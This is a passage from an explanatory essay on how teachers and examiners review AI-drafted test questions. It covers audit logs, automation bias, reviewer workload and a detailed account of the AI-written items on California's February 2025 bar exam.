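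Kim and colleagues conclude that the models were too lenient. They may be right, but one unusually strict expert would produce the same pattern, and Linde and colleagues found that four experts barely agreed on which items were suitable. The models also weren't lenient about everything. GPT-4o gave the lowest rating to 28 of the 180 individual options in the multiple-choice items, while the expert gave it to only four.

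The expert's written comments may be more useful than the averages. The expert pointed out that one answer appeared word for word in the passage, and questioned whether other items tested critical thinking or just reading comprehension. A second reviewer can check the first comment in under a minute and can at least argue with the others. But the trial had only one expert and one round of review, and it didn't measure whether the tool saved time. The models are also old by now, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

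*TeachMateGPT* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the reviewer sources instead of a second opinion. It is for science teachers in Bangladesh who write questions in Bangla for Class 8. The system looks up relevant passages in the national textbook and drafts a question from them. If it finds too little, it writes no question, which happened with two of 16 clear science requests in a test. A separate step scores how well the passages support each question. Weakly supported questions get a warning, but the teacher decides whether to keep them. Each question comes with the teacher's request, the sources, the scores and a log of the steps the software took.

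The system produced 198 items, and three teachers rated a sample without knowing which version of the software had written each one. They gave the full system 4.80 out of 5 for overall usefulness, compared with 2.00 for a basic system that also looked up passages. A manual check of 15 multiple-choice questions and the opening scenarios of all 55 longer questions found no factual errors. This is weak evidence that the multiple-choice questions are accurate, because even if 18 percent of them contained errors, a random sample of 15 would have none about one time in 20.

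When Faria and colleagues switched off the checking step, the teachers' rating for how well the items suited the curriculum fell from 4.90 to 3.25. But Faria and colleagues say the step only scores and flags items and doesn't rewrite or remove them, so it's unclear why the items would have become worse. The teachers rated the quality of the items, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the attached sources helped anyone find a mistake.

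Sources can even mislead. Suppose a system attached a statistics textbook passage to the disease-test item, and the passage said that the test is positive for 90 percent of people with the disease. The teacher would see a genuine, relevant source containing the number marked as correct. But that number is the chance that someone with the disease tests positive, and the item is about the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. The teacher has to check that the source answers the same question, which takes more care than checking that the number appears in it.

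TeachMateGPT's record also stops before the teacher's review. Its published data format has fields for the request, chapter, sources, answer options and key, but none for the model version, a teacher's edits or the person who approved the item. STAIR-AIG saves the reviewer's part of the record. A department would need both parts to trace an item from the textbook page to the exam.

### Objections to keeping logs

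The most common objection will probably be that keeping records takes too much time, since a teacher with a quiz to finish has little reason to fill in nine fields. But software can fill in most of them automatically, and Burke suggests that for a single course, a record can be as simple as saved chat transcripts. A record might even save time. When Yaacoub and colleagues tried their certificates on 500 AI-written computer science questions, average review time fell from about 64 seconds per question to 44. However, the certificates also included the model's explanation of each question and highlighted the words that had influenced an automatic classifier, so the time saved may not have come from the history. Yaacoub and colleagues also don't report whether the faster reviewers caught as many faults. The reviewers may have saved time by trusting the explanations instead of checking the questions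 themselves.

A full record is harder to justify for low-stakes work such as a weekly quiz, where the chat transcript and the final version are probably enough. The case for one is much stronger when an item will stay in a question bank for years, or when a wrong answer key could keep someone from getting a professional licence.

Exam security is a more serious problem. A full log contains the question, the key and several earlier drafts, so one leak could reveal more than a stolen exam paper. Even a rejected draft can give away a live item if the two differ only in their numbers. *Using Generative AI for Item Development* (American Institutes for Research, 2025) lists both content security and transparency as things to plan for, but a log that makes review more transparent also puts content at risk. The usual answer is to limit access. Reviewers see only the items assigned to them, a few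 people can open the full history, and the system records each time they do. An outside examiner can inspect the record after the exam, and the public can see totals, such as how many items reviewers changed, without seeing any questions. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since someone always has full access.

Teachers may also worry that edit logs will be used to monitor them. The worry is reasonable, because Duolingo partly uses its review records this way. The company times reviewers and may flag them for more training if they pass every item, as von Davier and colleagues explain. This might make sense for a company with a large review staff. In a school, however, a teacher might approve every item because the drafts were good, or work quickly because the topic is familiar. If a head of department judged teachers by their number of edits, teachers would soon make many unnecessary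 ones.

One safeguard is to record changes to the item but not how long the teacher spent on it. The school can also agree in advance to use the log to investigate items, not to appraise staff. Yaacoub and colleagues' design lets an institution replace reviewers' names with pseudonyms and keep the logs in-house. Pseudonyms offer little protection in a department with two statistics teachers, though, and someone must still be able to find out who approved a faulty item. A workable compromise is to store the list linking pseudonyms to names separately and open it only for a specific complaint.

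A log is also of little use if people can quietly change it, as Moodle users can by deleting versions of a question. Append-only storage lets people add entries but not alter or remove old ones, so a correction appears as a new entry after the mistake. Software can also make tampering visible by giving each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one used to calculate the next entry's. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so somebody outside the department should keep a copy of the latest one, taken, for instance, on the day of the exam.

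Append-only storage doesn't guarantee that an entry is true. A teacher can type "key checked" without checking it, or draft an item in a private chat window and paste in only the finished text. The log will then preserve a false or incomplete history. Entries that the software creates itself, such as the model's raw output, are harder to fake than a teacher's notes, but only if the drafting happens inside the system.

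A final objection is that the log might go unread. Supporters can reply that no one has to read all of it. Someone can look up one item after a complaint, a negative discrimination value or a change to a key, and then search for similar ones. But someone has to be responsible for doing this. STAIR-AIG's designers intended to use reviewers' comments and edits to improve the prompts and models that write the next items. In the published trial, the tool saved the comments and edits to a spreadsheet file, but the designers had not yet used them this way.

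## The case that approval cannot carry the weight placed on it

The first two positions both assume that a competent reviewer who reads a faulty item will usually notice the fault. Sceptics doubt this. They think people review AI drafts less well than their approvals suggest, and that the problem grows as the drafts become better and more numerous.

In an Education Week opinion piece, *You Can Use AI to Create Assessments in a Snap. You Shouldn't*, Cipriano, Huggins-Manley and Lu (2026) urge caution about using AI to build, score or interpret tests. In a 2024 survey reported by Education Week (2026), about 36 percent of teachers and school and district leaders thought AI would make standardised testing worse within five years, and about 19 percent thought AI might improve it. The argument against relying on approval is narrower than a general distrust of AI, since someone can welcome AI drafts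 and still think that a teacher's approval is weak evidence that an item is sound.

### Reading an answer instead of working it out

A teacher who reviews the finished draft of the disease-test item sees C already marked as correct and can approve it without working out the key, which a teacher writing the item from scratch would have to do.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (Morilova, 2024) lists this tendency, known as automation bias, among the significant challenges for educational testing.

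Long-term reliance on AI drafts may also make reviewers less skilled. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, apply older research on automation to education, mainly to students who learn from AI tutors. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves people to monitor a system, which they do poorly, while their skills fade from lack of use. By the same reasoning, teachers who stop writing questions could gradually become worse at spotting flaws in them.

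Ordinary exam review makes automation bias hard to measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one way to measure it in pathology, which is to count how often someone abandons a correct initial judgement for the AI system's wrong one. But an exam reviewer who sees the answer key from the start never records an initial judgement, so these changes can't be counted.

### An experiment with 2,784 participants

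The safety report cites a randomised experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), *Bias in the Loop*, in which 2,784 people checked figures labelled as coming from AI. The participants were crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, not educators. Each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a claim, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the participant marked correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the claims, so they knew which were wrong.

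They varied three things at random and then scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong claim.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Whether people who rejected a figure had to enter the right one | With the extra step, people rejected fewer claims and missed more errors, but also rejected fewer correct claims |
| Whether the first three claims were all right or all wrong | No meaningful difference |
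| Whether the most accurate 10 percent would earn a bonus | No meaningful difference |

The first result supports the sceptics' claim that people let more errors through when correcting them takes more effort. However, people also raised fewer false alarms, and overall accuracy didn't fall. It was 68 percent with the extra step and 66 percent without it, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors.

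Questioning a correct exam answer key usually wastes a few minutes, but students lose marks when a reviewer misses a wrong one. So a review process could become worse for students without becoming less accurate overall.

This is also a problem for supporters of edit logs. If reviewers must log a reason for changing an item but not for approving it, correcting takes more work than accepting. Beck and colleagues suggest giving the jobs of judging and correcting the material to different people.

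The other two results give the sceptics less support. Three correct claims in a row did not make participants careless, contrary to what sceptics might expect, although someone working through an item bank might see hundreds of sound items in a row. The bonus may have failed because it was small, or because participants were already trying and the task was hard.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants surveyed a week earlier, those with less favourable views of AI were more accurate. They missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct claims. The researchers measured these attitudes rather than assigned them, so some other difference between the groups could explain the result. Still, the result suggests that a school should hesitate before giving all its reviewing to the colleague keenest on AI.

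Participants caught 82 percent of garbled figures and about 77 percent of figures that were in the table but belonged to another year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. The wrong key in the disease-test item is closest to this last kind, because a reviewer has to understand conditional probability to see the mistake. A statistics teacher should do much better than a crowdworker here, but only by applying that knowledge to each item, since careful proofreading won't reveal the mistake.

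The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show that the suggestions made people less accurate. Their scores were still unimpressive, given that someone who rejected every claim without looking at the tables would have been right on four of the seven, or 57 percent.

### When faults become rare

More than half of the scored claims in that experiment were wrong. In a bank of good AI drafts, perhaps one answer key in a hundred would be wrong, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. The evidence comes from visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an image of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that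 radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, so training doesn't remove the problem.

One explanation is that people who rarely see a target start to demand stronger evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyse the effect this way in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. In exam review, a teacher who has just seen 200 correct answer keys might briefly doubt the next one and attribute the doubt to tiredness.

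If the same miss rates applied to 1,000 exam items, a reviewer would miss 35 faults when 500 items were faulty, but only three when ten were. Better drafts would still produce a much better exam, even though the reviewer would miss a larger share of the faults. Most of the improvement would come from the drafting, because reading all 1,000 items would only reduce the share of faulty ones from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent. That reduction may well be worth the effort for a licensing exam. But the soundness of an approved bank is weak evidence that anyone reviewed it carefully.

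The miss rates from visual search studies may not apply to exam review. In visual search, the target is visible and people decide quickly, whereas a reviewer finds a wrong key by solving the problem. Reviewers who solve every item should notice when their answer differs from the key, however rarely that happens. But after a long run of correct keys they may stop solving, and the visual search studies don't measure how often that happens.

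### Three thousand items

Suppose a department has a bank of 3,000 items and a reviewer spends four minutes on each, for a total of 200 hours. Teachers in the United States work about 50 hours a week and spend less than half of that time directly with students, according to a US Department of Education report cited in THE Journal's *The Role of AI in Assisting Teachers and in Formative Assessments* (2023). The review would take one teacher four full working weeks, or up to eight if the teacher kept teaching and gave up all planning, marking and meetings.

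The four-minute figure is an assumption, so the table compares it with two averages from earlier sections. Yaacoub and colleagues' reviewers took about 44 seconds per question with certificates, and Law and colleagues' six Hong Kong specialists took nine minutes between them.

| Review time per item | Hours for 3,000 items | 50-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 44 seconds | 37 | 0.7 |
| 4 minutes | 200 | 4 |
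| 9 minutes | 450 | 9 |

Before AI, this problem was rare because people wrote questions so slowly that few departments would have had thousands of new ones waiting for review. At the Hong Kong specialists' pace, writing 3,000 questions would take 2,130 hours. With AI, drafting them would take about 60 hours.

Most teachers never need 3,000 items. At four minutes per question, a 20-question quiz takes 80 minutes to review, which is a lot for one evening but feasible. Ten colleagues could split the 3,000-item bank and spend 20 hours each. The workload argument is therefore strongest for item banks and for courses that give every student a different version of an exam. Reading only a sample, or leaving some checks to software, would reduce the hours further, but someone would then be approving items that nobody had read.

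People often respond to faulty AI material by asking teachers to review more. In September 2026, KTRH's *As Schools Lean on Ai, HISD Parents Find 'Misinformation' in School Classwork* reported that Houston parents had found a map with misspelled or made-up places and a story in which the characters' names changed. This was classwork, not an exam, and the radio station didn't say whether a teacher had checked it. Jean Burk, who wrote a test-preparation programme, told the station that teachers were overwhelmed. She also said they should add a quality review and have the AI audit its work a second or third time. Both points are reasonable, but overwhelmed teachers will struggle to follow the advice.

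It is less certain that hurried reviewers trust AI more. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study that found time pressure made people rely more on automation and another that found it made them rely less. But even a suspicious reviewer needs time to work through the problem.

### Who answers for a missed fault

The workload also raises a question of fairness. If the department gives one teacher 20 hours to approve all 3,000 items, that leaves 24 seconds for each. The disease-test item alone takes about a minute to solve. Even a skilled teacher cannot check every key in that time, yet their name will be on every approval. If a student later loses a university place because of a wrong key, the record will name the teacher and not whoever set the deadline.

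Most guidance puts responsibility on educators. Reid, French and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated multiple-choice questions in health science education*, want faculty to keep oversight of every assessment, whoever or whatever drafted it. For state testing programmes, the Center for Assessment (2026), an American non-profit, wants human experts to keep primary responsibility for defining what a test measures and for validating it. A sceptic can agree with both and still object to making people responsible without giving them the time to do the work or the authority to refuse it. A detailed edit log could make this worse, because it would record the exact second the teacher approved a question but not how little time the department had allowed for the review.

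Accountability can't make up for the missing 180 hours, although somebody does have to answer to students, and people may take more care when their name is on the result. The safety report gives some support for this effect, listing accountability among the things that affect how strong automation bias is.

Under a fairer arrangement, teachers would sign only for items they had worked through, and whoever commissioned the bank would sign for the rest. Much of the bank might then have no teacher's approval, which some departments would find embarrassing, but each remaining approval would mean that a teacher had worked through the item.

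### What could make review less passive

Human-written items are often faulty too. Reid and colleagues cite reports of significant flaws in up to 85 percent of multiple-choice questions written by experienced educators, and in 70 percent of the questions in a Spanish entrance exam for medical residents. These flaws include clues that give away the answer and distractors that don't work, so the figures don't measure how many answer keys were wrong. But they show that approval was imperfect evidence long before AI. A sceptic could answer that human authors had usually at least worked out the answer, and that slow writing kept the number of items manageable.

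Experts may also be less prone to automation bias than crowdworkers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. All four studies that didn't find the bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and the evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did realistic work. This is probably the best objection to applying Beck and colleagues' results directly to teachers. A lecturer checking next week's exam for their own course has expertise and a strong reason to care, but it's less clear that they would still be as careful by the 2,000th item for a shared bank.

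A promising way to keep reviewers active is to hide the key until they have answered the question. For the disease-test item, the reviewer would see the stem and the four options, choose B, and only then learn that the draft key was C. The software would ask them to resolve the difference before they could approve the item. This would have several advantages:

- The reviewer has to solve the problem before either accepting or rejecting the item, so accepting is no longer so much easier.
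- The log contains the reviewer's own answer, which is better evidence of checking than a signature.
- The department can count how often reviewers abandon a correct answer after seeing a wrong key, which is the measure of automation bias that ordinary review can't provide.

Hiding the key wouldn't catch every fault. A reviewer who confuses the two probabilities would choose C, see that it matched the key and feel more confident than before. The method also wouldn't reveal that an item was too easy or tested the wrong part of the course. A reviewer in a hurry could guess, or paste the question into a chatbot. No published study seems to have tested whether hiding the key helps teachers find more faults in AI-written exam items.

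Researchers have tested a related idea, selective prediction, on clinicians. The software withholds suggestions that are likely to be unreliable, so clinicians have to judge those cases themselves. According to *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more false negatives, meaning that clinicians more often missed a condition that was present. An exam tool could hide the key whenever two models disagreed about it. The clinical result is a reason to test such a tool before relying on it, because a measure that helps on average can still increase the most serious mistakes.

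Reid and colleagues recommend training reviewers, giving them checklists and building better review software, but they don't test these measures. Departments could also rotate reviewers so that nobody reads hundreds of items in a row, though this seems untested for exam items too.

Experiments on visual search suggest that some obvious remedies may not work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven measures meant to reduce missed rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and telling people whether they had been right. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as we would expect if the bursts had made them more willing to report a target without making them better at recognising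 one.

The equivalent in exam review would be planting items with known faults among the real drafts and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Extra false alarms would be a smaller problem than in cancer screening, since a second look at a sound question harms nobody. But planted faults may not be the best use of reviewers' time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding planted cases found no more cancers than having two people read each image. Two independent readers might also suit exams, but at four minutes per item each, they would need a total of 400 hours for the 3,000 items.

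## Whether reviewers find the faulty questions: the California bar exam of February 2025

Anyone who wants to practise law in California must pass the state's bar exam, a two-day test with essays, a practical writing task and 200 multiple-choice questions. AI drafted 29 of the multiple-choice questions for the February 2025 exam. About 4,200 people took the exam, and so much went wrong that the state changed its law to require an audit. The resulting report, the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026), makes this the best-documented case of educators and experts reviewing AI-written questions, because the auditor could compare reviewers' judgments of questions with what happened to those questions later.

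Most of the trouble came from the testing platform, which froze and crashed, rather than from AI. The State Bar of California, which licenses lawyers and runs the exam, adjusted the scoring, raising the pass rate from about 36 percent to about 65 percent. Candidates also complained about the questions.

### Why a testing consultant wrote law questions

The State Bar used to buy its multiple-choice items from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit. The NCBE doesn't allow remote use of its items, and the State Bar wanted a remote exam to cut costs. In August 2024, the State Bar hired Kaplan, which also prepares people for bar exams, to write new items for an exam six months away.

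The contract named seven subjects but not the topics within them. Kaplan could reuse items from the State Bar's exam for first-year law students, so it wrote very few new ones in the three subjects that exam covers. But the first-year items had nothing on police searches, confessions or several other topics in criminal procedure, and covered only part of negligence. The State Bar noticed the gap in October. Staff assumed Kaplan had no time to fill it, and on 30 October they emailed ACS Ventures to ask for more items. ACS was the State Bar's psychometric contractor, hired to analyse how the exam and its questions performed.

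ACS had already drafted some items with AI. In August, it had advised the State Bar to try out 49 items in an experimental exam in November, but Kaplan's contract provided only 35. The State Bar asked ACS for the other 14. Eleven of these did well enough to go into the February exam. ACS drafted the remaining 18 AI items after the October email.

The State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, a petition filed in April 2025, describes how ACS wrote prompts for the missing topics, ran them through ChatGPT and edited the drafts into a standard structure. ACS didn't check whether the law was right, whether an item was biased or whether it suited a new lawyer. The State Bar's reviewers were responsible for those checks.

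### How the State Bar reviewed the items

Panels read the items first. The 17 panelists, mostly law school staff and recently licensed lawyers, judged whether each item was accurate, unbiased, on the right topic and at the right level. They could recommend keeping, revising or replacing it. They didn't know whether an item came from Kaplan, the first-year exam or AI, so they couldn't judge the AI drafts more leniently or more strictly.

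A single subject expert then edited the items. His first instruction was to make sure the key was correct. State Bar staff checked grammar and style, approved the items and finalised the exam on 10 January 2025.

Twelve days before the exam, the State Bar asked the expert to read all 200 items again. He found 60 that needed small corrections to wording or grammar and another six that might be legally wrong. Staff had already printed the exam materials and loaded the questions onto the testing platform, so they made none of the changes. The State Bar's executive director later acknowledged learning about some typos from Reddit, according to Axios' *California bar exam's AI scandal sets stage for high-stakes retake* (2025). If those typos were among the expert's 60 corrections, the State Bar had a list of them before the exam.

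### What the reviewers caught

After the exam, ACS analysed the results and the State Bar left 29 items out of the scoring. There were also 29 AI items, but only six of them went unscored. The auditor looked up what each reviewer had thought of the 29 unscored items.

| Stage of review | Found a problem | Found no problem |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 17 | 12 |
| Expert's first review, after his edits | 0 | 25 |
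| State Bar's approval | 0 | 29 |
| Expert's last review | 13 | 16 |

The expert's first review covers only 25 items because he hadn't seen the other four. In his last review, six of the 13 problems were possible legal errors and seven needed minor corrections.

The auditor argues that the process should have identified nearly all the items with problems. The table looks bad for the reviewers, but two of its rows are weaker evidence than they seem. Every item on the exam had the State Bar's approval, so the approval rate for the unscored ones had to be 100 percent. Any item the expert had rejected outright presumably wouldn't have been on the exam. Kaplan had to submit more than 400 questions by December, and the exam used 117 of its items. Some of the others may have been meant for later exams, but reviewers may also have kept many faulty items off the exam, and a true detection rate would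 have to include those.

The 29 unscored items are also a poor guide to which items were faulty. ACS removed 17 because they had negative discrimination, meaning that weaker candidates were more likely than stronger ones to get them right. It removed eight more to reach the planned total of 175 scored items, and another four because the expert had doubts about the law. One of the eight was a contracts item that met all of ACS's targets, with 66 percent of candidates answering correctly and a discrimination of 0.23. One of the 17 was a constitutional law item that only a few candidates could answer, apparently because of an on-screen malfunction that no reviewer could have foreseen.

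The panels' figure, 17 out of 29, is hard to interpret without knowing how often they objected to items that turned out well. The auditor found only a limited correlation between the reviews and whether items were scored, but doesn't give the panels' verdicts on the other 171 items. The panels had also read earlier drafts, so when a panel objected to an item that still did badly in the exam, the panel may have been right and the later edit may have failed to fix the problem.

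The expert's marks in his last review were almost no help in predicting which items would perform badly. He marked 66 of the 200 items, including 13 of the 29 unscored ones (45 percent), so he must have marked 53 of the 171 scored ones (31 percent). But four of the 13 were unscored only because he had marked them. Without those four, he marked 9 of 25 unscored items, or 36 percent, only slightly more than the 31 percent for scored items.

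His review still found possible legal errors that the statistics missed. The State Bar's petition lists the statistics for every unscored item, and all six items with possible legal errors had positive discrimination, from 0.04 to 0.20. The rule that removed the 17 items with negative values would have kept all six. One of them, in criminal law, had a discrimination of 0.20, and 90 percent of candidates got it right. The expert, in turn, raised no legal concern about any of the 17. An exam that relied on either method alone would have kept the faults that only the other found.

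It's unclear how many of the 17 a more careful reader could have caught. In one property law item by Kaplan, 8 percent of candidates chose the key, 68 percent chose the same wrong answer, and discrimination was −0.12. The key may have been wrong, as in the disease-test item, or many good candidates may have misremembered the rule. The published statistics don't include the item's wording, so they can't show which happened.

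### Whether the AI items were worse

The California State Auditor's table *Questions ACS Ventures Developed Exhibited Performance Issues at a Disproportionately Higher Rate* (2026) compares the three sources of questions. The table below adds the State Bar petition's figures on negative discrimination and possible legal errors.

| | AI (ACS) | Kaplan | First-year exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items on the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
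| Flagged for poor performance | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
| Left unscored | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| Possible legal errors | 0 | 4 | 2 |

ACS flagged 13 of the 29 AI items and 27 of the other 171. If the flags had been assigned at random, a gap this large would appear less than once in a thousand exams. Six of the AI items and 23 of the others went unscored, which is much weaker evidence of a difference. Chance alone would leave at least six AI items unscored about one time in five, and if four had gone unscored instead of six, the two rates would have been about equal.

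None of the six possible legal errors in the 200 items was in an AI item. That would happen by chance about four times in ten, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT was more accurate on the law than Kaplan's lawyers.

The number of flags also depends on the limits ACS used. According to its summary in the State Bar of California's *Appendix of Exhibits in Support of Request*, ACS flagged an item if fewer than 30 or more than 80 percent of candidates got it right, if its discrimination was below 0.10, or if fewer than three of the four options each attracted at least 5 percent of candidates. By those rules, 20 of the 29 AI items should have been flagged, not 13. One AI item in civil procedure missed two of the limits, yet the summary shows no flagged AI items in that subject. Some human-written items also went unflagged. Three of Kaplan's evidence items had a discrimination of zero or less, but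 the summary shows only two flagged. ACS apparently used looser limits than the ones it printed. Negative discrimination is a safer basis for comparison because its cut-off is zero. The AI items still did worse on that measure, and they also had four of the six most negative values on the exam.

A question's subject also matters. The figures below come from the California State Auditor's *Sources of February 2025 Bar Exam Questions, Issues, and Removals From Scoring* (2026).

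| Flagged items | AI | All other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law and torts | 12 of 21 (57%) | 8 of 36 (22%) |
| The other five subjects | 1 of 8 (13%) | 19 of 135 (14%) |

The AI items did badly only in criminal law and torts, the two subjects where ACS was filling the gap. These topics may have been harder to test well. Another possible reason is that most of the AI items in these subjects were new, while the eight in the other subjects had probably been pretested in the November experiment. ACS had written two items per subject for that experiment, and the State Bar had kept only the best performers.

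The human-written items had also received more attention from lawyers. Kaplan's lawyers wrote and edited them over several rounds before submitting them, then revised them in response to the reviewers' comments, and the expert read them again. No lawyer had checked the AI items before the panels saw them. The comparison is therefore between AI drafts that a testing company had tidied up and human drafts that lawyers had repeatedly revised. ChatGPT has also improved since late 2024. A lawyer who used a current model and checked each draft might do much better, but the exam provides no evidence either way.

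### The 23 items that skipped expert review

The November experiment created a conflict between expert review and pretesting. The expert hadn't read 33 of the 49 items, because the State Bar didn't think there was time. The State Bar then picked the 35 best-performing items for the February exam. The expert hadn't read 23 of these, and staff decided not to have them reviewed or edited because they wanted to preserve the pretest data.

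The reason was respectable, since pretest results apply only to the version of an item that people answered. If an editor replaces a distractor that nobody chose with a more tempting one, some candidates who would have picked the key will pick the new distractor instead, and the old difficulty figure no longer holds. The State Bar also used the 23 items as benchmarks for judging the rest of the exam, so changing them could have affected those judgments.

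But reading an item doesn't change it. The expert could have marked each of the 23 as usable or unusable, and staff could have dropped the unusable ones without losing data on the rest. At four minutes per item, the rate assumed in the previous section, this would have taken about an hour and a half. Legal checking may be slower, but even a full day would have been little time to spend on a licensing exam.

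Correcting a key doesn't invalidate the data either. Candidates don't see which option the examiners marked correct, so a programme can recalculate the statistics from their stored answers, as with the disease-test item. However, a change to anything candidates do see requires a new pretest. The simplest solution is to finish expert review before pretesting, as the National Board of Medical Examiners does. A version history also helps if it links each set of statistics to the exact wording tested, because an editor can then see which data a change would invalidate.

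The State Bar eventually left four of the 23 items unscored. Two of the four were among the six that the expert had flagged for possible legal errors, although both had been among the best-performing items in November. An item can separate strong candidates from weak ones and still misstate the law, for instance if the strong candidates have all learned the same simplified rule the writer had in mind.

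The State Bar of California told the Supreme Court in its petition that at least one subject expert had reviewed each item before the exam. This was true, since the expert's last review covered all 200. But for these 23 items it was the only expert review, and it came too late for staff to change anything.

### What the records showed

The California State Auditor worked from the State Bar's tracking spreadsheet, emails, contracts and interviews (*Audit Objectives and the Methods Used to Address Them*, 2026). The spreadsheet let the auditor trace items from their source through each review to the final scoring. The panels had read the items without knowing which came from AI, so the AI items could be compared with the rest only because each item's source was recorded. The auditor could not establish how reliable the spreadsheet was, so some counts may be slightly off. The auditor still considered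 the evidence as a whole strong enough to support the findings.

The records were much less clear about who had decided to use AI. The analyst who had managed question development told the auditor that nobody still at the State Bar could say who decided to ask ACS for questions. The email of 30 October shows that a program director sent the request, with a copy to the director of admissions. The director of admissions and a lawyer in the same office had also discussed AI drafting with ACS in May 2024. But none of them told the State Bar's executive director, its board or the committee responsible for the exam's content. The justices of the state Supreme Court, which has the final say over who may practise law, hadn't known either, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Supreme Court Wants Bar to Explain AI Exam Questions* (2025).

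A log of edits to each item wouldn't have solved this problem. It might have shown that ChatGPT wrote the first draft, but an executive who didn't know that AI was involved would have had no reason to open it. The State Bar needed a rule about who had to approve such a decision, and its chief of admissions told the auditor that no such rule existed.

The State Bar's contract with Kaplan required the company to disclose in writing any use of AI before delivering the affected questions, and to keep records of that use for at least four years after the contract ended. The clause was mainly there to protect the State Bar's copyright. ACS did use AI, but its contract had no such clause because it didn't cover writing questions.

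The expert's list of six questions with possible legal errors was on file before the exam, but the State Bar told ACS about them only after ACS had chosen the 175 questions to score. ACS had already happened to drop two of the six, and it then removed the other four. If the State Bar hadn't passed on the list, those four would have counted towards people's results.

### Failed review or hurried review

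Panels, an expert and the State Bar all approved an exam in which one item in five had performance problems. Sceptics can take this as proof that approval is weak evidence of quality, but the auditor's comparison with the NCBE supports the reply that this review was unusually poor.

| | NCBE | State Bar, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to develop items | Up to three years | Six months |
| Subject experts | 14, two for each subject | One for all seven subjects |
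| Items pretested | All | 35 of 200 |

The State Bar also had no written criteria for choosing panelists. Staff mostly contacted people they had worked with or knew through law schools. The current chief of admissions agreed that, in hindsight, the work had been rushed.

The 66 problems the expert found in his last review stayed in the exam because the State Bar had asked for the review too late. Four of the six possible legal errors were in questions he had passed in his first review. He may have missed them while working through batches of questions under pressure, or later edits may have introduced them. Either way, a second reading found problems in questions he had already approved, which is a good argument for using a second reader and for reviewing the finished text.

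When the State Bar advertised for subject experts in April 2025, more than 110 law teachers applied in just over a week, so a shortage of willing experts doesn't seem to have been the problem.

It's less clear that more time would have caught the 17 items with negative discrimination. The expert read them all in their final form and had no legal objection to any. Even with up to three years and 14 experts, the NCBE pretests every item before it counts, so it evidently doesn't expect careful reading to find every faulty question. Smarter Balanced, the school testing programme discussed earlier, withdrew almost a quarter of its items after students had answered them. By that standard, leaving 29 of 200 items unscored isn't extraordinary for an exam made mostly of untested questions.

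We can't check how much better an unhurried review of bar exam questions would do, because the NCBE doesn't publish statistics on its questions. The nearest comparison is the Swiss specialty exam, whose organisers removed none of its 12 AI-written questions, but that set was small and hand-picked.

The California case is therefore strong evidence against review in which one person covers every subject and has no time to correct what he finds, but weaker evidence against review in general. It also suggests that approval without pretesting is not enough for a high-stakes exam, since even the expert's last reading of the finished exam gave little indication of which questions would perform badly.

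### One contractor with several jobs

ACS drafted the AI items, ran the panels that reviewed them, analysed how the items performed and recommended which should count. Critics attacked this arrangement in an opinion piece in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, as soon as it became public. The auditor concluded that the arrangement made it look as if ACS had influenced each stage, and the State Bar accepted that it increased the risk of a perceived conflict of interest.

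The figures don't suggest that ACS protected its own work. ACS flagged the AI items at nearly three times the rate of the others, and it removed all six AI items with negative discrimination. It kept 7 of the 13 flagged AI items in the scoring and 12 of the 27 flagged items from other sources, which is a small difference. ACS's representative told the auditor that keeping some flagged items gave the exam the best coverage and reliability. This is plausible, because the State Bar had ordered most of the AI items for topics on which it had few other questions. Still, the same choices would have been easier to trust if an independent analyst had made them.

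In April 2025, the State Bar expressed confidence in the validity of the questions, Newsday reported. According to the petition, removing the 29 items raised the reliability of the multiple-choice section from 0.87 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, above the target of 0.80. But reliability measures how consistently the whole set of items ranks candidates, so it can be high even when several questions are bad.

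The State Bar also pointed out that the AI items it scored had an average discrimination of 0.18, close to Kaplan's 0.21 and the first-year exam's 0.19. But this comparison leaves out the worst-performing items. Across all 29 AI items, the average was 0.13, compared with 0.19 for all of Kaplan's and 0.18 for all the first-year items. The difference between the two sets of figures shows how much the checks made after the exam improved the set of scored questions.

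The auditor criticized staff for introducing AI without a clear process and without telling the people in charge, but didn't object to AI as such. The Supreme Court itself had recommended in October 2024 that the State Bar look into new technologies, including AI, for its exams.

### What California changed

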